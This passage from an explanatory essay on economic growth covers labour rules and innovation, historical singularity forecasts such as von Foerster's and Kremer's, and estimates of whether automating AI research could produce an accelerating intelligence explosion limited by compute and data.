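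That estimate depends on the model, because no experiment shows how the region would have fared with peaceful labour relations. It also concerns where manufacturing took place. If a car plant opens in Tennessee instead of Michigan, the Rust Belt loses jobs but the country may lose little output. Most of the region's decline came before the mid-1980s, and it slowed as strikes became rarer, which fits the model. But national productivity growth did not return to its post-war rate when the strikes stopped.

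The Mercatus Center, which generally favours free markets, reviewed 147 studies and concluded that firms often cut research and investment when unions win large wage increases. It blames this on American laws that give one union a monopoly on representation, not on workers having a collective voice.

### Dismissal laws that encouraged invention

Other protections can encourage innovation. Viral Acharya, Ramin Baghai and Krishnamurthy Subramanian studied American states whose courts began to restrict unfair dismissal in the 1970s and 1980s. The rules changed in different years, so the researchers could compare firms in states that had just changed with firms in states that hadn't. Patenting rose by more than a tenth where courts required employers to act in good faith, a rule that stops a company from firing someone to avoid paying what it owes them.

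In their explanation, the hold-up problem comes from the employer rather than the worker. An engineer who spends three years on a risky project depends on her employer to reward her if it succeeds. Without protection, the company can dismiss her once it has the invention and keep the whole gain. If she expects this, she will choose safer work or put in less effort. A dismissal law makes the employer's promise to reward her more believable, and it may also protect her if an honest attempt fails.

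More patents did not necessarily mean higher productivity. David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler studied American protections against wrongful dismissal and found that fewer new firms opened and TFP fell in existing factories. They called the results tentative, partly because employment had unexpectedly grown. If both studies are right, the laws helped people invent things but made it harder for workers to move to the firms that could use them best.

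Rachel Griffith and Gareth Macartney compared subsidiaries of the same multinational companies in European countries with different dismissal laws. The companies patented more in countries with strong job protection, but placed their more technologically advanced work in countries where protection was weak. An employee with a secure job has good reason to learn a company's existing products in detail and improve them. A radical project may require the company to hire a new team and dismiss it if the project fails, which is expensive under strict dismissal laws.

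This is the opposite of the French result, in which regulation reduced small improvements but not radical ones. The results probably differ because the French threshold penalises a firm for growing slightly, whereas dismissal law penalises it for changing its workforce. A study that combines both rules into one index of "rigid labour law" and compares it with patent counts could easily find no effect, even if each rule had a strong one.

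### Frey's theory of search and scale

The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *How Progress Ends* (2025) that the same institution can help a country at one stage and hold it back at the next. New techniques come mostly from decentralised search, in which many people try different approaches and no single authority can stop them. Suppose an unusual idea has a 20% chance of convincing any one backer. Its chance of being funded is 20% if a ministry makes every decision, but 89% if the inventor can approach ten independent backers. The ten backers will also waste more money on bad ideas.

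Frey argues that bureaucracy has the advantage once it is clear which technique works. Large organisations can standardise the product, train thousands of people and build at scale, but their routines and political influence then protect the established technique. A country keeps growing only if it can return to decentralised search when the gains from the old technique run out, which its earlier success makes harder. Frey therefore gives Cardwell's Law, the observation that no society stays highly inventive for long, a more specific cause than vested interests alone.

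Japan is one of his main cases. After the Second World War, its companies adopted foreign techniques and improved them step by step. They kept employees for decades, bought from long-standing suppliers, and worked closely with banks and the trade ministry. This system suited cars and consumer electronics very well but software much less, because American start-ups could raise venture capital and hire experienced engineers away from older firms. The timing of Japan's slowdown fits this explanation, since Fumio Hayashi and Edward Prescott estimated that Japanese TFP growth dropped from 2.4% a year in 1983–1991 to 0.2% in 1991–2000.

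The crash in Japanese share and land prices around 1990 may also explain Japan's slowdown. Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap found that banks kept lending to insolvent companies to avoid admitting their losses, which discouraged healthier competitors from investing and hiring. This was also an institutional failure, but more of banking than of lifetime employment or industrial planning. Japan had also nearly caught up with the leading economies by 1990, so its growth would have slowed under any institutions. Part of its later stagnation reflects the ageing of its population. From 1998 to 2019, output per working-age adult grew slightly faster in Japan than in the United States.

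Frey's Soviet case is more extreme. In the 1930s the planners bought factory designs and machinery from American companies and moved millions of people from farms into industry. Central planners could copy known techniques on a huge scale, but inventing new ones was much harder because a manager's bonus depended on meeting the year's target. Suppose a new assembly line would raise a tractor factory's output by 20% but required a two-month shutdown. The manager would miss the target and lose the bonus this year, and the planners would raise the target next year. Nobody outside the plan could start a rival factory to prove the new line was better.

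Soviet growth slowed from the 1950s onwards, as Frey's theory predicts. But William Easterly and Stanley Fischer showed in 1995 that the slowdown could have happened without any decline in TFP growth. The Soviet economy kept adding machines faster than workers, and each extra machine added less to output because machines could not easily replace workers. On this reading, innovation was weak throughout and did not fade as the economy moved from copying to inventing. The result depends on their estimate of how easily machines could replace workers, which is difficult to measure in a planned economy.

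Frey's theory is also easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. In the 1980s many Western observers attributed Japan's lead in electronics to the close ties between its firms, banks and government, and expected that lead to last. To test the theory, someone would have to say which institutions suit a new technology before knowing which countries will succeed with it.

Rigid institutions also don't easily explain the American slowdown. The United States had venture capital, mobile engineers and few restrictions on hiring, yet its productivity growth fell after 1973 and again after 2004. Frey warns that large American companies have gained market power and use lobbying to protect it. That could have contributed to the slowdown after 2004, but market concentration rose mainly after 1980, too late to explain the one that began in 1973.

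### Whether labour rules could explain the slowdown

Growth in American output per hour fell from 2.7% a year before 1973 to 1.5% over the next two decades, a drop of 44%. The table compares that drop with the measured effects of labour institutions, assuming that growth is proportional to innovation. The union estimate also assumes that a third of all patents come from firms where a union has won an election, which is probably too high.

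| | Fall in innovation | Percentage points off growth of 2.7% |
|---|---|---|
| A rule like the French threshold | 5.4% | 0.15 |
| Unions at firms with a third of all patents | 2.9% | 0.08 |
| Fall needed to explain the slowdown after 1973 | 44% | 1.2 |

It would take about eight rules as harmful as the French threshold to produce the American slowdown. Many labour rules together could have a larger effect than any one of them, but some, like the good-faith rule, seem to raise patenting. The calculation also leaves out delays in adopting existing techniques, which patents don't measure. Such losses can be large. Charles Bean and Nicholas Crafts found a penalty of about one percentage point where British companies bargained with several unions.

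Timing is a more serious problem for the labour explanation. French companies with 50 employees have had to form works councils since the 1940s, and French productivity then grew faster than ever before for almost thirty years. In the United States, the unionised share of workers fell from about a third in the mid-1950s to about a tenth today, while productivity growth slowed. British unions lost much of their power after 1979, but British output per hour has grown very slowly since the 2007–2008 financial crisis.

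The slowdown also hit countries with very different labour laws. American employers can usually dismiss a worker without giving a reason, while French employers need valid grounds, yet productivity growth fell in both countries after 1973. A shared cause is more likely than each country separately tightening its labour rules. Harder ideas could be that cause, since all rich countries use much the same technology. The 1973 rise in oil prices, which hit these countries together, may also have contributed, as may the fact that western Europe and Japan were running out of foreign techniques to copy.

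The growing difficulty of finding new ideas only partly explains when growth slowed. If each percentage gain in productivity takes a little more research than the last, growth should weaken gradually unless research effort keeps pace. A gradual decline does not explain the sudden fall in growth around 1973 or the American recovery between 1995 and 2004. Bloom and colleagues' findings are better evidence for why a huge increase in research failed to speed up growth than for why growth slowed when it did.

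Strict labour law is a common explanation for why Europe gained less than America from computers. It may account for some of the gap, but at least part came from management practices that the law had not prevented firms from changing. American productivity growth pulled ahead of Europe's after 1995, mainly in industries that used computers heavily. Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen compared workplaces within Britain and found that those owned by American multinationals got more output from their computers than those owned by other multinationals, although all of them operated under British labour law. They attributed the difference to how American companies hired, promoted and dismissed people.

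## Long-run growth models and forecasts of a singularity, 1960 to 2026

Growth has mostly sped up over thousands of years, though it slowed after 1970 compared with the decades just before. World population grew by about 0.06% a year between the years 1 and 1500, but by 2% a year in the 1960s. Some forecasters therefore treat acceleration as the normal pattern and the slowdown as an interruption. If the old pattern resumed, their formulas would reach a *singularity*, a date at which population or output becomes infinite.

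### Von Foerster's forecast for November 2026

The best-known date came from three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Biologists usually assume that a crowded population grows more slowly, because its members compete for food. The three engineers argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may cope better with nature and grow faster. Their formula was:

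N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

*N* is world population in year *t*. The exponent is almost 1, so population roughly doubles whenever the time left before late 2026 halves. The formula gives about 2.8 billion people for 1960. The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so naming Friday 13 November was a joke. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve because the crowd would squeeze them to death. They also made the serious point that keeping the population constant would mean cutting the birth rate by about half.

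The growth rate of world population peaked in 1963, three years after the paper appeared, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). Population still stayed above the formula's forecast until around 1993. In 1980, for example, it was 4.45 billion, compared with a forecast of about 4.0 billion. By 2024 the world had about 8.2 billion people. The birth rate is now less than half its 1960 level, and the United Nations expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, as Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) reports.

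Forecasts based on other data give different dates. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fitted a similar curve to estimates of world output from the year 1 to 1973, and that curve reaches infinity on 23 July 2005. *Hominid evolution* (2010) moved the population date to about 2040, using a curve that matches the data up to 2000. A curve can evidently fit two thousand years of history and still fail within a few decades, so the fit alone is a poor reason to believe the forecast.

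### Kremer's model of people and ideas

Von Foerster and his co-authors said little about why a larger population would grow faster. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained it partly by assuming that an idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people have twice as many ideas, and all of them can use every idea. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population.

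The other assumption, from Thomas Malthus, is that when better technology raises incomes, the population grows until incomes fall back to subsistence. Output per person in the model is A × (Z / L)^α, where A is technology, Z is land and L is the number of workers. Bouscasse and colleagues used the same relationship for English wages. If α, which measures how much output depends on land, is one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people at the same income. The larger population has more ideas, which support still more people, so growth keeps speeding up.

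The model applies to all the people who can learn from one another, not to each country separately. Kremer's example is Belgium, which was much richer than the more populous Zaire because it could make better use of inventions from all over the world.

Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back to one million BC. Annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each extra billion people, and it was close to zero when population was close to zero, as the model predicts. The fit depends heavily on recent centuries. Population explained 92% of the variation in growth when every period counted equally, but only 62% when longer periods, mostly early ones, counted for more. The early figures are also irregular. In Kremer's table, a population of 50 million in 1000 BC was growing by 0.14% a year, while a population of 190 million in AD 400 was growing by only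 0.03%.

He also compared societies that lost contact with one another when rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa. Larger regions could support more people from the start, and by 1500 the regions' order of technical development matched their order of size. The people of Flinders Island had died out. This comparison is better evidence that population matters than a rising curve is, because many things besides population changed over time. But there were only five regions, and the largest also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

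### How to calculate the blow-up date

The date at which such a formula reaches infinity depends on only two numbers. Let *g* be the current growth rate of output *Y*, and assume that *g* is proportional to Y^b. The exponent *b* measures the strength of the feedback. If b is 0.5, a 1% rise in output raises the growth rate by half a per cent of itself, from 2% to 2.01%. Since output grows at rate g, the growth rate itself grows at rate b × g:

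dg/dt = b × g²

The result is easier to see in terms of 1/g, which changes at a constant rate:

d(1/g)/dt = −(1/g²) × dg/dt = −b

So 1/g falls by b every year, and the growth rate becomes infinite when 1/g reaches zero:

years to infinity = 1 / (b × current growth rate)

If the growth rate g starts at 2% a year and b is 0.5, 1/g starts at 50, falls by 0.5 a year and reaches zero after 100 years.

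| Years from now | 1/g | Growth rate | Output (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2% | 1 |
| 50 | 25 | 4% | 4 |
| 75 | 12.5 | 8% | 16 |
| 87.5 | 6.25 | 16% | 64 |
| 100 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

Halving either b or the growth rate doubles the wait, and if b is zero there is no singularity. Historical data don't determine b very precisely. Von Foerster's curve implies a b of about 1, and Johansen and Sornette's curve in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* implies about 0.53. At 2% growth, the wait would be about 50 years if b is 1 and 95 years if it is 0.53.

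In Kremer's simple model, b is 1. His regression gives growth of about 1.6% a year for the 1960 population of 3 billion, so the formula above puts the blow-up 63 years later, in 2023. That is close to von Foerster's date, but Kremer did not forecast a blow-up, because a fuller version of his model predicts that population growth will eventually slow.

The infinity comes from treating growth as continuous. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) points out that its model has no singularity if growth happens in separate steps. If output changes once a year, for example, each year's output is a finite multiple of the previous year's. Growth could still become extraordinarily fast well before the blow-up date, as it does in the table.

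Growth can accelerate in this way even if ideas get harder to find. In Kremer's model, population grows 1/α times as fast as technology. Because this adds inventors, the returns to research effort (r) only need to exceed α, or one third in the example above, rather than 1 for growth to accelerate. Kremer considers an extreme case in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology. Growth would then be additive if population were constant, but with population feedback b is still two thirds, so growth is hyperbolic.

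### Why the acceleration ended around 1960

Kremer's fuller model explains why the loop eventually broke. Population can only grow so fast. If technology improves by 1% a year and α is one third, population has to grow by 3% a year to keep incomes at subsistence. If it grows more slowly, people get richer.

At low incomes, richer families have more surviving children, but at higher incomes they have fewer, partly because of education and the rising value of parents' time, especially women's. Origo adds that families had fewer babies as more of their children survived, and that contraception and the move to cities also lowered births. Once incomes pass the level at which population growth is highest, further technical progress makes people richer but slows population growth. Output then no longer feeds back into the number of potential inventors. Alexander (2019) says this cancelled the singularity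 that von Foerster had forecast.

This cause of slowing would have ended the acceleration even if ideas had stayed easy to find and labour institutions had not resisted machines. On its own, it only explains why growth stopped speeding up. If ideas got no harder to find, a constant number of researchers would keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. A fall in the growth rate needs another cause, such as ideas getting harder to find.

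The timing also fits imperfectly. In Kremer's model, technology is likely to keep speeding up for some time after population growth peaks, because the population is still rising. But American productivity growth fell about ten years after the peak. Birth rates had been falling in Britain since the 1870s and in France for longer, yet productivity in the leading economies grew faster in the mid-twentieth century than before.

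Rich countries could keep expanding research for so long because they trained a growing share of their people to do it. That also makes r hard to estimate. Kremer assumed that technology in the leading economies grew by 2% a year while population grew by 1%, which implies an r of 2. Bloom and colleagues counted research effort, which grew much faster than population, and their national figures imply an r of about one third. AI that replaces researchers could speed up its own progress if r were 2, but not if it were one third. Bloom and colleagues' measure seems more relevant to AI, because it counts the work that AI would do, but it is of little use for the distant past, when hardly anyone did research for a living.

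### Hanson's growth modes and his warning of decline

Growth could also have risen in a few large jumps. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes history as a series of *growth modes*. Within each mode, the world economy doubles at regular intervals until a new way of living begins a mode with a much shorter doubling time. The table uses Hanson's more recent round figures.

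| Mode | Doubling time | Length of the mode | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 2 million years | 8 |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 8,000 years | 8 |
| Industry | 20 years | 140 years so far | 7 |

Farming grew 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry 50 times as fast as farming. If the next jump is in that range, the economy will double every one to five months. Each earlier mode lasted about eight doublings, so a new one would be due within decades. Hanson's 2000 paper estimated a doubling time of two weeks or less. Hanson usually guesses that the cause will be some form of digital mind, either AI or software copies of human brains.

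The forecast rests on only two jumps. *A note on historical economic growth* concedes that there is no strong reason for the timing or size of growth modes to follow a pattern. Hanson also considered a much slower next growth mode, in which the economy would double every two years. Even if that mode went through 20 doublings, more than any mode so far, it would last only 40 years. On a scale of centuries, his forecast therefore differs less from a hyperbolic curve than it first appears.

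In November 2026 Hanson warned that the industrial mode will probably not last. He noted that earlier transitions had false starts. Some people in the Middle East settled down more than 13,000 years ago and later went back to wandering, and ancient Greece and Song China had bursts of growth that resembled industrial growth. He thinks modern cultures are drifting towards habits that don't sustain them, with falling fertility as the clearest sign. He expects innovation to fall even faster than population, and groups like the Amish, who double in number about every 20 years, to replace today's majority. He thinks human-level AI in a largely free market could prevent this, but he expects governments to regulate AI too tightly for that.

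The first part of Hanson's argument is Kremer's loop in reverse, with fewer people having fewer ideas. But a smaller population that keeps its existing knowledge would still improve technology, but more slowly. His case for a return of farming culture therefore also depends on his claims about which groups will grow and what they will keep. Those claims are much harder to support, because they require the Amish and similar groups to keep both their birth rates and their way of life for many generations.

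### Roodman's model and Garfinkel's objections

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) added chance to the hyperbolic curve. In his model, growth still tends to speed up as output rises, but random shocks can raise or lower output, which changes later growth too. A plague that shrinks the economy, for example, also slows its later growth. The model therefore gives a range of dates at which output would become infinite. Roodman fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and obtained a median date of 2047. He did not think output would really become infinite. He took the result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable, and noted that it could end in collapse if the economy used up natural resources.

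*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) examined the data behind such models and found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. Ben Garfinkel agrees that growth accelerated in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he thinks a single change from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well, and that would give less reason than a long trend to expect another acceleration.

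His main objection concerns the early figures. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Different series also share sources, so they don't confirm one another when they agree. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Angus Maddison relied heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for all his population figures before 1500. Kremer used the same atlas, DeLong (1998) used Kremer's figures to estimate world output, and Hanson used DeLong's estimates. DeLong also inferred many early incomes from population growth, assuming that the relationship observed between about 1850 and 1950 had held earlier.

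A modest error in one population estimate can reverse the result. In Kremer's table, population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. Annual growth was about 0.04% in the earlier period and 0.06% in the later one, which looks like acceleration. If the true population in the year 1 was one and a half times as large, growth in the later period was only 0.03%, slower than in the earlier one.

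Garfinkel adds that the model probably exaggerates how much early growth came from innovation, and that it may not predict hyperbolic growth with a key parameter estimated from recent data. For example, Bloom and colleagues' r of about one third is right at the threshold when α is one third.

In the comments on Garfinkel's article, one reviewer of an earlier draft accepted that the figures for the year 1 were too uncertain to show acceleration, but thought that removing them only left the question open. A model with three separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong. He also argued that three fixed rates fit the more reliable data after 1500 very badly, because the growth rate kept rising. In Kremer's table, population growth rose from 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century to 0.58% in the early nineteenth and 2% in the 1960s, with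 setbacks along the way.

But growth can also rise gradually without any feedback. If farming starts at 99% of output and grows by 0.1% a year, while industry starts at 1% and grows by 3%, total growth is 0.13% at first, 0.5% after a century and 2.3% after two. Someone who fitted a hyperbolic curve to those 200 years would forecast a singularity, even though total growth can never exceed 3%. The reviewer accepted that a small, fast-growing part of the world could produce an apparent jump in this way. Gradual acceleration after 1500 is therefore much weaker evidence for Kremer's loop than it first seems.

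*A note on historical economic growth* argues that losing the long hyperbolic trend would weaken the case for explosive growth but not end it. If growth rose in jumps, another jump could follow. Many economic models also predict explosive growth once machines can do both research and production, whatever happened before 1500. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls such growth impossible, but it tells us much less about how likely another jump is, since Garfinkel's alternative is a change that happens only once.

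### Which part of the Industrial Revolution to carry forward

Historians know far more about the Industrial Revolution than about population in the year 1, so it is a better place to look for a precedent. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) explains that if the period did break with the earlier trend, new technologies can sometimes change the growth of the whole world economy. AI Impacts' rough plot of world output against its doubling time puts the period almost exactly on trend, but the plot relies on the same doubtful early data.

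Others cite the Industrial Revolution to argue for caution. In *The economic impact of AI* (2023), Tyler Cowen observes that growth in that period was hardly astonishing, and he expects AI to raise growth by a noticeable but not shocking amount. In *The Great Inflection?*, economist Matt Clancy and research scientist Tamay Besiroglu debate whether AI would break with historical growth rates.

Clancy made a more precise comparison in July 2026. He found that British growth per head had risen about fifteenfold, but that growth had already varied widely from year to year, so he measured the change in standard deviations (roughly how far a typical year lies from the average). A shift of the same size today would raise growth to about 2.8% a year.

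This result depends heavily on the choice of measure. Suppose, using round numbers that roughly reproduce it, that British growth rose from 0.1% to 1.5% a year, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that growth today is 2%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The British rise was then 1.4 points, or 0.28 standard deviations.

| What carries over from the Industrial Revolution | Calculation | Growth today |
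|---|---|---|
| The multiple | 2% × 15 | 30% |
| The added percentage points | 2% + 1.4 points | 3.4% |
| The number of standard deviations | 2% + 0.28 × 3 points | about 2.8% |

The multiple is the least reliable of these because its denominator is close to zero. Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development* puts growth per head at 0.13% a year from 1086 to 1700 and 0.48% from 1700 to 1870, a less than fourfold rise. If growth before the Industrial Revolution had been exactly zero, the multiple would have been infinite, but that would not imply that AI will make growth infinite.

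Standard deviations avoid this problem, but they measure how clearly a change stands out from year-to-year variation. In a farming economy, much of that variation came from harvests, and good and bad harvests largely cancel out over time, whereas faster average growth accumulates. In the example, faster growth would leave British incomes after a century four times as high as they would otherwise have been, while an increase from 2% to 2.8% would leave incomes just over twice as high. Clancy's comparison is a useful reply to anyone who assumes that AI would also raise growth fifteenfold. But the variability of British harvests has no obvious connection with what AI could do, so 2.8% is not an upper limit on growth.

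### Escaping land and escaping labour

An analogy based on a cause is more likely to carry over than one based on a growth rate. *Explosive growth from substitution* draws on work by Bouscasse and colleagues to argue that growth took off in Britain because new techniques let people produce more without needing more land. After 1750, population, wages and the stock of capital all grew quickly, which should have made land scarcer and raised rents steeply. Rents stayed nearly flat, so land must have mattered less to production, a change the essay attributes to steam power and coal.

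Labour may play a similar part today. Companies can build more machines, but they can't quickly produce more workers, which limits how fast an economy can grow if it needs workers for most tasks. In a simple model where capital grows in step with output and the number of workers is constant, output grows at the rate of TFP growth divided by labour's share of income. With TFP growth of 1% a year, output grows by 1.7% a year when labour's share is 60%, by 3.3% when it is 30% and by 10% when it is 10%. Growth is six times as fast in the last case as in the first, although technology improves at the same rate in both.

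Fast growth would also require heavy investment. If the capital stock is worth three years of output, growing it by 10% a year means adding new capital worth 30% of annual output, on top of replacing what wears out.

The historical half of the analogy has weaknesses. By Crafts's estimates, steam came too late to have caused a take-off around 1800. Coal is a better candidate, since people burned it for heat long before steam engines were common. Britain also used land in other countries by importing cotton and, later, large amounts of grain. The world as a whole could not escape its dependence on land through imports. Britain's own dependence on land fell slowly, by a little under half in a hundred years, according to Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates.

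The essay is cautious about the other half. Labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s, and labour has a much wider range of economic uses than farmland ever had. For growth to be explosive, the AI sector would have to become most of the economy and need very little labour, including for building data centres, making chips and generating electricity. According to the essay, nobody has seriously tried to measure how much labour that supply chain uses. Even if AI needed hardly any labour, people might spend much of their new income on services that still depend on human workers, such as health care.

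Economists at the AI company Anthropic have modeled a case in which AI takes over almost all knowledge work. They treat each job as a set of tasks, some of which AI can speed up or take over. In their most extreme scenario, American growth reaches 15% a year and output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*. This scenario, which Anthropic says is not a prediction, assumes that AI systems repeatedly improve themselves and that businesses adopt them very quickly. In Anthropic's modest scenario, output is 1.6% higher.

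Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark went further when he presented these figures in October 2026. "The singularity is here," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). He meant that AI had begun to speed up the research that produces better AI and other technology, not that output was about to become infinite. In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which follows 12 indicators of explosive growth, found no decisive evidence of it in the economy as a whole. The absence of a boom in 2026 doesn't rule out a later one, since electric motors spread through American factories for decades before productivity growth rose.

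## AI that improves AI: whether the acceleration would last

Clark was talking about research on AI, which could speed up long before the wider economy does. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965, in a passage that Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design even better ones. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

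Others had made similar forecasts by extending trends. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that the historian Henry Adams started in 1904 from the rate at which coal output doubled, and later predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Good gave a reason to expect acceleration, but it doesn't guarantee acceleration, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the first successful plain-paper photocopier, which Xerox launched in 1959. It saved Xerox's staff some time while they developed the next model, but far too little to make photocopiers improve faster and faster.

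### How the software loop works

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a feedback loop that could run on software improvements alone. The paper has more than 20 authors, including Clark, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In their account, AI systems write code, run experiments and look for better ways to train models. The improved software gets more work out of the same chips, so a company can run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who improve the software again. AI could also help design better chips, but these take years to manufacture and install, whereas a company can use better software almost at once.

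The AI workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. If an AI system needs about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work, that is enough to match 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that no computing power goes to customers and that expert-level systems would need no more of it to run than today's. If they needed 100 times as much, the central estimate would fall to 200,000, still far more than the thousands of researchers at the leading companies.

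In the British coal and steam loop, better techniques led to cheaper fuel and iron, but people still had to design each new engine. In Kremer's population loop, better techniques led to more people, who took about 20 years to grow up. In the software loop, better techniques lead directly to more research effort, and much faster. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Even at the slowest of these rates, a fixed budget would pay for 20 times as much AI research after about 16 months. American research effort took from the 1930s until now to grow that much. But part of the fall in price came from cheaper hardware, so software alone would take longer.

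### Whether each doubling gets shorter

Once AI does all the research, research effort grows in proportion to the quality of the software (*A*). Under the idea production function, each doubling of *A* then multiplies its growth rate by 2^(λ − β). Assuming λ is 1 and the returns to research effort (r) are 1.6, β is 1/1.6, or 0.625, and the growth rate rises by a factor of about 1.3 with each doubling. Progress speeds up, because each doubling takes about 77% as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the second takes about 4.6. If r is 0.7 instead, progress slows down, because each doubling takes about 135% as long as the last, and the second takes about 8.1 months.

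| | r = 1.6 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 4.6 months | 6 months | 8.1 months |
| Fifth doubling | 2.1 months | 6 months | 20 months |
| Tenth doubling | 18 days | 6 months | 7 years |
| Total time for ten doublings | 2 years | 5 years | 27 years |

Ten doublings would make the software about 1,000 times as good by whatever measure *A* stands for. With an r of 1.6, the formula reaches infinity after about 26 months. With an r of 0.7, software keeps improving, but automating the research produces only a short burst of rapid progress.

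### Estimates of r for AI research

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. They compared the growth of research effort with past gains in efficiency, meaning reductions in the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. They measured effort by the number of different people who had published papers in the field. When both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

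Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists their results for two of these fields alongside earlier estimates.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision (Forethought) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

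Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and even that range could be too high. Computing power grew very quickly over the same period, and some software improvements work well only on large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, for example, brings large gains with a lot of computing power but much smaller gains with little. Crediting all of this progress to researchers would exaggerate what they could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

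The estimates could also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. Counting authors could bias r either way, because a narrow definition of the field misses people whose work helped and a broad one includes people whose work did not. The estimates measure the efficiency of training, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of running a finished model. Nobody knows whether research yields similar returns for training and running models.

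Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how fast progress could accelerate. Averaging across the three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how often software improvements now double training efficiency. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about a year and a half, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

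A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually expect duplicated work to keep the gain below twofold. With the same r but a λ of 1, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17. The calculation also starts from today's pace, although replacing thousands of people with millions of AI researchers should speed up progress immediately. The value of r matters more than either point, because progress would never become ten times as fast through this loop if r were below 1.

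### Computing power and data

Ho and Whitfill's method assumes that more researchers can keep making progress, but AI researchers also need chips for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model, and 10% for final training runs.

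In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, using data on how AI companies' use of each responded to changes in relative prices. Their estimates range from no substitution to fairly easy substitution. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs.

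More efficient software would not remove this limit by itself. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1% as much computing power as the final training run. A company that uses 90% of its computing power for experiments and 10% for the final run can then run up to 900 informative experiments. If a new algorithm halved the computing power needed for any given result, the company could run twice as many of its old experiments. But its final run would also achieve twice as much, and the old experiments would be too small to show what works at the new scale. The company could still run only 900 informative experiments, however many AI researchers it had.

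It is unclear whether experiments have to grow in this way. Developers already use small models to predict how larger ones will perform, and a huge AI workforce might find better ways to do so. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. If doubling either one alone hardly helped but doubling both nearly doubled the pace of progress, chips would be a serious bottleneck.

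The supply of chips is also growing, and has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. This economic loop could support the software loop, but it would be slower, and limits on electricity or capital could hold it back.

Data could be another bottleneck. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. But in mathematics and programming, AI systems increasingly learn from their own attempts, because a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right. AI research suits this approach fairly well, since a system can change training code and measure the result. Biology suits it less well because laboratory experiments can be slow and expensive. AI could therefore become much better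 at improving AI without becoming equally good at other work.

### Tasks that still need people

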